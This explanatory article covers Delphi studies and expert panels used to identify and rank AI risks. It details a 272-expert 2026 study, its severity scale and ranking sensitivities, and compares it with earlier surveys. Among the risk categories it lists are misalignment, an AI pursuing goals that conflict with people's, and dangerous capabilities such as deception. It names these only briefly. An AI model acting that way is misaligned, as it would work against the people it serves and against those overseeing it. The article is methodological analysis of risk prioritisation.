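# Expert panels and Delphi studies for identifying and ranking AI risks

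## How does an expert panel find and rank risks?

An expert panel is a group of specialists whose judgements an organisation collects on a matter that measurement cannot settle. Governments, regulators and companies use these panels to list the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause and to decide which to address first. When the organisers follow a fixed procedure so that they can compare and combine the answers, the practice is called expert elicitation. Its best-known form is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which the experts see the group's answers and may revise their own.

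Researchers ask experts to judge AI risks because data are scarce. An insurer can price car accidents from the records of millions of earlier ones, but no comparable record exists for an AI system that helps somebody make a pathogen. Organisations must still decide where to put money and staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says that organisations must triage because their resources are finite and risks differ in severity. The EU's AI Act also obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their products. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable of these models.

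In such cases, experts can offer something between knowledge and guesswork. In *The Delphi Method*, written at the RAND Corporation, Dalkey (1969) used "knowledge" for claims with a great deal of evidence behind them and "speculation" for claims with almost none. He called the broad area in between "opinion" and warned that an expert's opinion has a reasonable chance of being false. Much of what specialists believe about AI risk is opinion in this sense. Some of it, such as beliefs about how systems that nobody has built yet will behave, is closer to speculation, and Dalkey was unsure how much speculation helps a decision-maker even after a panel has refined it.

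### Naming, ordering and estimating

An expert panel can do three jobs, which people often confuse. It can identify hazards, which are sources of possible harm, such as a model that can write malware. It can rank risks, which are possible harms considered together with their likelihood and severity. Or it can estimate probabilities, such as the chance of a given number of deaths within five years. Ranking risks is separate from estimating their probabilities. A panel may agree that a regulator should address AI-assisted fraud before job losses without anyone having a percentage in mind. Two experts who both put the chance of a disaster at 2 per cent may still disagree on whether it outranks a smaller harm that is already happening.

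In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) follow ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, and separate identifying risks, analysing their causes, consequences and likelihood, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. They class the Delphi technique as a method of analysis, used to collate forecasts. Researchers on AI risk also use it to identify and rank risks, the two uses covered here. Probabilities are relevant here when someone has used them to rank risks. For instance, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who spread their probabilities over a severity scale, a set of levels of harm each tied to examples such as deaths or money lost.

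Ranking risks also requires value judgements. An expert who ranks a loss of privacy against a loss of money has to decide how much each one matters, and no later event will prove that decision right or wrong. Dalkey thought value judgements were vaguer than factual ones and closer to the speculative end of his scale, and he limited his experiments to factual questions.

### The Delphi method

In the early 1950s, Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range had narrowed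 to between 167 and 360.

RAND kept the report secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the procedure in an academic journal, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and industry adopted it, mainly to forecast technology. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers by practitioners, estimated that there were hundreds of Delphi studies in 1969 and perhaps thousands by 1974. They declined to define Delphi strictly and considered designing a study more an art than a science. Others saw this looseness as a fault. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted more rigorous questionnaire methods to replace it, except where it served as an informal aid to thinking.

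The inventors of Delphi wanted to improve on the committee. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) lists problems with face-to-face discussion among experts. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, and psychologists had found no significant link between a person's influence over a group and their competence in the problem. Much of the talk is irrelevant or repetitive, which Dalkey called noise. The group also pressures its members to compromise.

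Experts answer privately and anonymously, which keeps a dominant talker from swaying the group. Between rounds, the organisers send back a summary of the group's ratings and reasons. This controlled feedback limits noise because the panellists have no other way to communicate with one another. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size), which eases the pressure to compromise. No one has to sign a joint view, and it is normal for opinions to still differ in the last round.

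The median is also always at least as close to the true value as half of the panel's answers. If the true value lies above the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and the reverse holds if the true value lies below. For an organiser who cannot tell which expert is best, the median is therefore a safer choice than one expert picked at random, but the argument proves nothing more. Dalkey pointed out that a group has at least as much information as any of its members, and also at least as much misinformation.

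Some experts disagree only because they have read a definition differently or have not thought the matter through. Saeri and colleagues expect later rounds to resolve such disagreements, so that any that remain are more likely to be real.

A Delphi study begins with recruitment. The organisers decide which kinds of knowledge they need, draw up a list of people and write to them. Most of those people may never answer, so the panel may not have the balance the organisers planned. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 specialists to a two-round study of European AI governance. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Two of the first-round respondents and one of the second-round respondents came from industry.

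Next the panel needs a list of risks to rate. In an open first round, the experts write down the risks they consider important, and the organisers merge duplicates and settle the wording. Alternatively, the organisers can give the panel a prepared list, called a seed list. This saves a round and makes the result easier to compare with other studies. It also fixes much of the result in advance, because a risk missing from the list cannot come first unless the questionnaire allows additions, and splitting one broad risk into three narrow ones changes what the experts are comparing. An open round leaves more to the panel, although the organisers still decide which suggestions count as the same risk.

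The experts then rate each item and give reasons. The reasons matter as much as the numbers, because a panellist who sees only a median of 4 doesn't know why the others chose their ratings. The feedback usually contains the median, the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers) and a summary of the arguments. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the panel received four questionnaires, and the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. The organisers could then circulate these defences and collect counter-arguments. This draws out unusual knowledge, but it puts the work of explaining on the outliers. Experts near the middle can keep their answers without defending them, and an outlier who is short of time can avoid writing a defence by changing their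 answer to one inside the range.

The panellists are anonymous to each other, but the organisers often know who wrote what. Ojanen and colleagues had to know this to tell which people had answered twice.

Organisers can stop after a set number of rounds, when the answers hardly change, or when enough of the panel agrees. Further rounds usually bring the answers closer together. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases the spread kept shrinking from one round to the next. But experts drop out of long studies, and more rounds don't necessarily make the answers better. In a small experiment that Dalkey ran in 1967, the second-round answers were more accurate than those of the fourth and last round. Waiting for agreement also has a drawback, because a team that keeps asking until the panel agrees will nearly always have agreement to report. A stopping rule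 is easier to trust if the team fixed it before the first round. The final report should give the order of the risks, the spread of the answers and the main reasons on each side, because the order alone doesn't show how close the ranking was.

Some Delphi studies aim to set out the range of positions on a question, and the reasons behind them, rather than to reach agreement. In 1970 Murray Turoff, a physicist who worked as an analyst in the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, proposed this type of study, the policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. The organisers recruit people who are likely to differ. Ojanen and colleagues ran a study of this type. Unlike in the usual procedure, they let new experts join in the second round and passed on only general findings from the first. This gave them more variety, but the second-round panel did not go back over the first-round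 answers, so the study cannot show whether the arguments changed anybody's mind.

### Surveys, nominal groups and workshops

A single-round survey is the cheapest alternative. The organisers send one questionnaire, count the answers and publish the results. They can reach far more people than would complete three rounds, and each answer is independent of the others, which is useful if the organisers worry that feedback makes people conform. But a respondent who misreads a question never finds out, and an expert with decisive evidence cannot show it to the others.

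Members of a nominal group meet in person but debate little. Each person first lists risks in silence. The facilitator then takes one item at a time from each person until nobody has a new one to add, and the group discusses the list to clarify what the items mean. Finally, everyone votes privately and the facilitator adds up the votes. The silent start keeps the first speaker from setting the agenda, and taking turns gets quiet members' ideas onto the list. The method takes an afternoon, while a Delphi study takes months. However, it is less anonymous than a Delphi study because everyone hears who proposed each item, and the group must be small enough for everyone to take turns in one room.

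In a consensus workshop, the participants talk until they have a list that they can all accept. Organisers can structure this discussion, for example with a procedure in Resource papers in action research in which small groups compare their own lists of top items with the list of the whole meeting. Each group then either brings its list closer to the common one or prepares a short report, perhaps a minute long, with evidence for changing the common list. The groups are told not to use the report to persuade.

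In 1967, Dalkey tried structuring the discussions of two groups of five graduate students. For each question, they picked a leader by lot, listed all the relevant information on a blackboard and worked out several routes to an answer before settling on one. He still saw dominant members, noise and pressure to agree. But in a workshop, unlike a questionnaire, people can ask each other what they mean and get an answer at once. That may be worth the distortion when the panel is naming hazards, since one person's remark may remind another of something the organisers never thought of, but the case for a workshop is weaker when the panel is ranking them.

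### What the form of the question leaves out

The same opinions can produce different rankings, depending on how the questionnaire asks for them.

Most studies ask experts to rate each risk, often from 1 to 5. Ratings are quick, allow ties, and show whether an expert thinks all the risks are grave or none are. But experts don't have to choose between items, and when nearly every item gets a high score, their order depends on differences too small to mean much. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, for example, 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before they release a model, and 94 per cent agreed that they should do so before they train one, a difference of about two people. Experts also use scales differently, so one person's 3 may express the same worry as another's 4.

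A full ranking forces an expert to place every item above or below every other, including pairs that seem equally serious or that the expert has never compared. It also doesn't show how far apart the items are. An expert may consider the first item much more serious than the second but see almost no difference between the second and the ninth. Respondents to Ojanen and colleagues complained that ranking was difficult because they considered many of the options equal, and the researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round and kept five-point ratings.

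Asking experts for only their top three risks means they don't have to rank the rest. But a risk that every expert would have ranked fourth then gets the same result as one that every expert would have ranked last.

A made-up case shows how the same expert opinions can produce different rankings, depending on how they are counted. Ten experts consider five risks. Six of them put help with bioweapons first and four put it last, while all ten put cyberattacks third. If the organisers count how often each risk appears in an expert's top three, cyberattacks rank above bioweapons by ten mentions to six. If they average the full rankings, bioweapons rank higher, with a mean place of 2.6 against 3. Neither result shows that the panel is split into two camps over bioweapons, which may be the most useful thing for a decision-maker to know.

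If a questionnaire asks about severity, likelihood and perhaps other qualities separately, the organisers also need a multi-criteria method, which is a rule for combining the scores into a single ranking.

### Consensus thresholds, and why agreement is not truth

Before organisers can report that a panel agrees, they have to set a consensus threshold, which is the share of the panel that must give the same or a nearby answer. This threshold has no natural value. Ojanen and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study, which counted more than 80 per cent of respondents on the same side of a five-point scale as high consensus, more than 70 per cent as medium and more than 60 per cent as low. For the 22 people in their first round, that means at least 18, 16 and 14 respondents, so two people changing their minds can lift a statement from low to medium. A panel also reaches the threshold much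 more easily if a 4 and a 5 count as the same answer.

A panel can pass the threshold for agreement and still be wrong. RAND's experiments in 1968 suggest that agreement and accuracy are only loosely connected. Dalkey had students estimate facts they did not know but he could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. He expected groups whose members agreed to be closer to the truth. The correlation between the spread of a group's answers and the error of its median was 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The pattern became clearer when he averaged over many questions, with error rising steadily as the spread grew. Close agreement is therefore a mildly good sign across a long list of questions, but a poor guide to whether the answer to any single question is right.

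The students' errors were also larger than chance alone would produce in groups of that size, because the students leaned in the same direction. AI experts who have read the same papers and worked in the same few places could also agree because they share a mistake.

Those students were answering questions with known answers. Dalkey conceded that when no one can check the result, an organiser can say only that opinions converge. This was true of the first RAND panel's bomb estimates. Most rankings of AI risks also cannot be checked when they are published, and the parts that rest on values never can be. D. Sam Scheele, a contributor to Linstone and Turoff's collection, thought that any process of repeated refinement pulls strongly towards agreement. He advised organisers to counter this by deliberately including ambiguous and even disruptive items in their questionnaires.

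## What did the largest Delphi study of AI risks find?

The largest Delphi study of AI risks ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, published it in June 2026. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 finished all three rounds. They judged how severe the harm from 24 risks could become by 2030, who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. They also picked the three risks that worried them most. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers state that it did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

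The panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The meaning of this main result depends on how the researchers drew up the list of risks and what they counted as a catastrophe.

### Where the 24 risks came from

The study had no open first round. The researchers gave the panel a seed list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, built with colleagues. Slattery's team went through 74 existing frameworks, which together described 1,725 risks, and found that most of these fitted into 24 categories. They put each risk into the category that suited it best. (The study's supplement mentions only 43 frameworks, apparently because it describes an earlier version of the database.)

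The 24 categories fall into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content (three categories), privacy and security (two), misinformation (two), malicious use (three), people's interaction with AI (two), social, economic and environmental harm (six), and the safety, failures and limits of AI systems (six). Saeri and colleagues considered the categories of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, but found them too narrow, too closely tied to one set of rules, or at the wrong level of detail.

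A list made this way covers the risks that earlier writers chose to write about, which is a reasonable starting point, but its categories overlap more than they should in a ranking. The researchers explain in the supplement that they wanted clearly distinct risks, yet they concede in a footnote to the main text that two of the most important ones overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could do harm through misuse, through an accident or because the system's goals conflict with people's. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. An expert who worries about that scenario can therefore raise the scores of two risks, both of which finished in the top three.

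The list also mixes hazards with the harms that follow from them. Fraud is a harm, but "competitive dynamics", the race between developers or states, makes other harms more likely, as do weak regulation and a lack of transparency. Panellists dealt with this differently. One gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences belonged under other headings. Another gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment. Both approaches make sense, but the scores measure different things.

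### Dividing 100 points

Experts rated severity only for the risks in which they said they had expertise. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express uncertainty in a way that a single score from 1 to 5 would not. For example, one panellist put 70 points on "substantial" harm from discrimination and 30 on "severe". If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the mean severity of that answer is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.3.

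The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies as a result.

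Each level had examples in ten areas of harm. Three of the areas show how the scale worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
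| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

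The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. The scale treats harms in the same row as equivalent, even when they seem very different. For example, it puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a loss of $100 million. The researchers suspect that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and they think that fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study.

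The financial column also has a gap, with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an early version, financial catastrophe began at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found this figure too low, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the task harder without adding much precision. At least one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in this range.

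Deciding which losses to add up is a bigger problem. Some panellists took $100 billion over five years to mean $20 billion a year, and one of them wrote that, by that reading, AI-assisted financial scams had already passed the threshold for catastrophe. Someone who pictured a single enormous fraud would have answered very differently. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe on the scale even if society as a whole is flourishing.

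### The severity ranking

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% | 68 |
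| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% | 71 |

"Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control among the owners of the most powerful systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread by accident. Deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

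The chance of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts placed on the top level. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. The intervals show how much the result depends on which experts answered, but they don't account for the possibility that the panel as a whole is wrong.

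Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The chance was 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation. All 24 risks still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

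Competitive dynamics drops out of this group, having fallen from 16.6 per cent to 7 per cent. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or the risks may have had further to fall. The last reason can't fully explain the result for competitive dynamics, which started below dangerous capabilities and power centralisation but lost a larger share of its score than either. The wording of the scenario may also have contributed, because if companies and governments are all making sensible efforts to reduce risk, they have to some extent stopped racing already.

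One panellist noticed that the estimated effect of mitigations on overreliance (trusting AI systems too much) was about five percentage points, and wondered how much of this came from people's preference for round numbers. The study can show that experts expected mitigations to help, but its estimates of how much are rough.

### How firm is the order?

The top five risks scored too close together for their order to be useful. The first and fifth means differ by 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5. If the average expert rating false information had moved 5 of their 100 points up one level, that risk would have tied with the first three. The five intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all contain the range from 16.9 to 18.1 per cent. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two risks are equal, especially when some of the same people rated both, but they give an organisation no good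 reason to fund work on the first risk before the fourth.

Mean severity also treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. Suppose one expert puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe", while another puts 20 on "minor", 30 on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic". Both answers have a mean of 3.5, although the first expert sees no chance of a catastrophe and the second sees a one in five chance. These views imply very different financial losses, because "severe" begins at $100 million and "catastrophic" at $100 billion.

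The same answers give a different order if the risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe, which matters to an organisation that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes. Weapons and cyberattacks move up to second place and power centralisation to third. False information falls from fifth to seventh at best, behind governance failure (about 14 per cent) and misalignment (about 17 per cent). Misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of people, is missing from the published top five but is roughly level with competitive dynamics on this measure.

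The order changes again when experts say what worries them most. For this question, everyone saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8 per cent
- power centralisation, 23.5 per cent
- disinformation and influence, 22.1 per cent
- loss of consensus reality, 21.6 per cent
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6 per cent

Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a set of facts because they see such different, personalised information. Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, are missing from this list. Overreliance is 8th among the top concerns but only 20th by severity. Little more than a quarter of the experts picked the most common choice, so the panel did not agree on a first priority.

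Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent, or may have cared about things the severity scale leaves out. The study can't separate these explanations because the question and the group answering it changed at the same time. The data are public, so someone could check by comparing the top concerns of the experts who rated each risk with those of the experts who didn't.

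Different experts rated different risks in the severity ranking. The number with the relevant knowledge to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the finding that environmental harm stays above 10 per cent even with mitigations rests on at most 34 people. This method excluded people with no knowledge of a subject, but an expert who rated only environmental harm never had to compare its severity with that of a cyberattack. The researchers acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. The ranking would still hold if they all exaggerated by the same amount, but nobody knows whether they do.

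Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on the catastrophic level, which the averages conceal. A mean of 20 per cent could come from a panel in which everyone says 20, or from one in which a quarter say 80 and the rest say zero. The researchers did not apply a consensus threshold to severity because they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for answers spread over several levels. The severity ranking is an average of opinions rather than a consensus.

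### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible?

The researchers did apply a consensus threshold to vulnerability and responsibility, which experts rated from 1 to 5 for seven kinds of actor. The panel rated people and organisations that use AI, and those affected by its decisions without using it, as the most vulnerable. Both groups had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Firms that supply computing power and data usually had a median of 2. Makers of general-purpose models were in between, at 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

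Makers of general-purpose models had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). People affected by AI decisions had medians of 2 or 3. The researchers describe users' responsibility as moderate at most in their results, but as moderate to high in their discussion.

Experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They judged the information sector (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance to be highly vulnerable across the risks.

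Saeri and colleagues conclude that those who could reduce the risks have too little reason to do so, because most of the harm falls on others. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the loss alone, while everyone benefits. The ratings are consistent with this argument, but the study didn't test it, since nobody asked the experts how companies respond to incentives. The researchers also point out that aviation and medicine have the same problem, and that laws and liability help reduce it there.

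The responsibility score combines who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. One panellist gave governance actors a low score for fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for crimes in the way that criminals are. Another expert could agree with that comparison and still give them a 5, because only governments can pass laws. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the two experts disagree.

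The researchers published inconsistent versions of their consensus rule. In every version, at least 90 per cent of the ratings must lie within one point of the median. In the main text, more than 60 per cent must also fall exactly on the median, but in the supplement the threshold is more than 50 per cent. The captions of the supplement's charts mention only the 90 per cent condition.

The difference matters in close cases. Suppose that ten experts rate an actor's vulnerability as follows:

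2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5

The median is 4. Nine of the ten ratings, exactly 90 per cent, lie between 3 and 5, which meets the first condition. Six of the ten, or 60 per cent, are exactly 4. The panel has therefore reached consensus under the supplement's rule, which requires more than 50 per cent, but not under the main text's rule, which requires more than 60 per cent.

The choice of rule also affects one of the study's broader findings, that experts agreed most about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the pairs of actors and risks with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. When the median is 5, more than half of the experts must have answered 5, because no higher answer exists. Such a pair always meets the supplement's second condition, while a pair with a median of 3 may not. If the researchers applied that condition,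 it produced part of the contrast. If they used only the first condition, the contrast is more impressive, because only two ratings (4 and 5) count towards consensus around a median of 5, while three (2, 3 and 4) count around a median of 3.

### How others reported and criticised the results

Several public accounts of the study overstate what the experts said. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance at one in five that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. But the percentages it used are the chances of reaching the top level in any area of harm, and a loss of $100 billion without any deaths would qualify. On MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, a caption describes the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic. This implies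 that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but the bars show that experts gave that outcome about a fifth of their points on average.

The University of Queensland (2026) gave a single figure in its press release, a probability of at least 10 per cent that AI will cause catastrophic outcomes within five years, but the panel never estimated an overall probability. If the panel's estimates are consistent with one another, the chance that at least one of the 24 risks becomes a catastrophe is at least 21.5 per cent, the highest estimate for any single risk. If 18 risks had a chance of 10 per cent each and were independent, that chance would be about 85 per cent. The overall probability depends on how closely the risks are linked. Saeri and colleagues think they probably are linked, and warn against reading a high overall probability into their results.

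The researchers argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite US Bureau of Reclamation guidance on dam safety. This comparison works only if the percentages are roughly right. In a footnote, however, the researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They call 10 per cent a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. They also note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The case for treating these risks as serious may still be sound, but the study can't show that they exceed a safety limit.

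Independent criticism has been scarce so far. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the study on an online forum on 11 June and received one comment, from Vasco Grilo. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the experts had estimated the risk from all sources, not only from AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, but may just have become associated with them because people now use it for practically everything. The thread contains no reply from Slattery.

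A panellist had already raised much the same problem. Some medical formulas overestimate how well certain patients' kidneys work, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant. The panellist asked whether to count all the resulting deaths as harm, or only those that the most likely alternative would have prevented. The published definitions of the two scenarios don't settle this, because both describe what companies and governments do in a world that has AI.

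Counting only the harm that AI adds would probably change the order of the risks as well as their scores. Fraud and cybercrime are older than modern AI, so AI has added only part of the harm they cause. All of the harm done by an AI system pursuing its own goals would count, because that danger would not exist without AI.

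## What have other expert panels on AI risks found?

Before the 272-expert study, several panels ranked AI risks or the measures against them, with fewer people or only one questionnaire. Discrimination, disinformation and the concentration of power often rank near the top. Experts agree much less about measures, and the order of both risks and measures depends on how the question is worded.

### Which risks came first?

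*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a Delphi study that began in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The researchers listed 1,200 experts and invited 231 of them, mostly Europeans or people working in Europe. The first round brought 41 usable answers, the second (March to June 2020) 26 and the third (September and October 2020) 43.

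In the open first round, each expert named the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI and big data, and the researchers grouped the answers. Lack of transparency got 19 mentions, discrimination and lack of privacy got 17 each, and loss of human decision-making got 12. Concentration of power got only five, job losses three, and the "awakening" of AI two.

In the second round, the experts rated a longer list of issues, including some from the researchers' other work. They scored each issue from 1 to 5 for its reach, its significance and the attention it was likely to attract. Misuse of data scored highest for reach, discrimination for significance, and job losses for likely attention.

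Because significance usually scored higher than attention, Stahl and colleagues suggest that most of the issues get less attention than they deserve. This inference is shaky because there is no basis for comparing a 4 for significance with a 4 for the likelihood of a public debate. It is also unclear what the experts meant by significance, because the questionnaire defined it as the impact on individuals, while the paper's results section describes it as importance to society.

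In the first round of a policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues, in April and May 2024, 22 European experts chose up to three risks to democratic societies from a fixed list of eight. Twelve (55 per cent) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten (46 per cent) chose disinformation and nine (41 per cent) chose discrimination. Job losses and inequality got seven votes, as did the erosion of citizens' knowledge. Privacy got five, as did the safety and security of advanced AI systems. The panel was small, and the gap between first and third place was only three votes.

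The same experts also ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance. The chips, data centres, energy and water that AI needs came first, with a mean rank of 3.38, and the misalignment and safety risks of advanced models came fourth, close behind at 3.76. Safety therefore looks fairly important here, although it looked like a minor concern in the previous question. The experts may have considered it a serious danger but not mainly a danger to democracy. The switch from choosing a top three to ranking every item may also have contributed to the difference.

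Between the two rounds of that study, from 13 to 25 May 2024, the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for an advisory body on AI. The results appeared in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which the advisory body published. The survey was a single questionnaire without feedback. The organisers invited people from their own networks and kept adding others during the survey, particularly from regions often left out of discussions of AI. Half the respondents came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

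The respondents rated 14 kinds of harm by how concerned they were that each would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. These six had the highest shares of "concerned" and "very concerned" answers among those that the advisory body singled out:

- damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation and impersonation, 78 per cent
- use by states in armed conflict, 75 per cent
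- inequality caused by unequal control over AI, 74 per cent
- malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, 72 per cent
- discrimination, 67 per cent
- use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance, 65 per cent

Twelve of the 14 harms worried a majority of respondents, so the survey shows general alarm more clearly than it separates priorities. The top-ranked harm also depends on who answered. Western respondents were most worried about information (a mean of 4.28 out of 5), while respondents from the rest of the world put armed conflict first (4.20), followed by inequality (4.14) and information (4.13). Women were more worried than men about every harm, with the largest gap on human rights violations.

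Only two harms worried fewer than half of the respondents: unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, including loss of human control, and unintended interactions among several systems. But the question covered a period that ended in November 2025. An expert who considered loss of control the gravest danger but did not expect it before 2035 should have given it a low score. An expert who thought a harm was already terrible but would not get worse should also have scored it low. The scores show which harms respondents expected to get worse soon, which is only part of what an organisation needs to know to set priorities.

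The advisory body made limited use of the ranking. It argued that managing risks takes more than listing or prioritising them, and that policymakers should ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. Of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer to an open survey question about this, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

### Which measures did experts prefer?

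Experts readily support safety measures when they consider each one separately. Almost everyone in the survey of 51 experts mentioned earlier supported risk assessments, but nobody had to give up one measure to get another. Experts agreed less in studies that asked them to choose between measures or to judge whether a measure was likely to happen.

In their second round, Stahl and colleagues asked the panel to rate 52 measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. The panel rated education campaigns, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice among the highest. No legislative option reached the top 15, and many were in the bottom 15. This surprised the researchers because governments and the EU were discussing new laws on AI.

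The scoring rule may explain part of the surprise. The researchers ranked the measures by their average score for desirability, feasibility and probability, which lowers the rank of measures that experts want but don't expect. For example, a hypothetical new law that scored 4.8, 3.2 and 2.5 would average 3.5. It would rank below an education campaign that scored 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9, for an average of 4.0, even though the experts found the law more desirable.

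This could have happened with the real scores. Across all 52 measures, desirability averaged 3.99, feasibility 3.62 and probability 3.21. Experts rated enforcing human rights laws as more desirable than feasible. Codes of conduct and high-level expert groups, which already existed, scored higher for probability than for desirability. A ranking by desirability alone would show whether the panel really preferred education to legislation. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the differences were too small to support an exact order, so they discuss groups of measures instead.

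The third round changed the order again. Forty-three experts chose up to three of the 15 measures that had survived the second round:

- methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, 16 votes
- frameworks, guidelines and toolkits for developers, 13
- dialogue with the people affected and scrutiny by them, 10
- education campaigns, 6
- investigative journalism, 5

The first three were the most popular choices, while education and journalism had fallen into the bottom half. The experts could not vote for legislation because its average score had already eliminated it.

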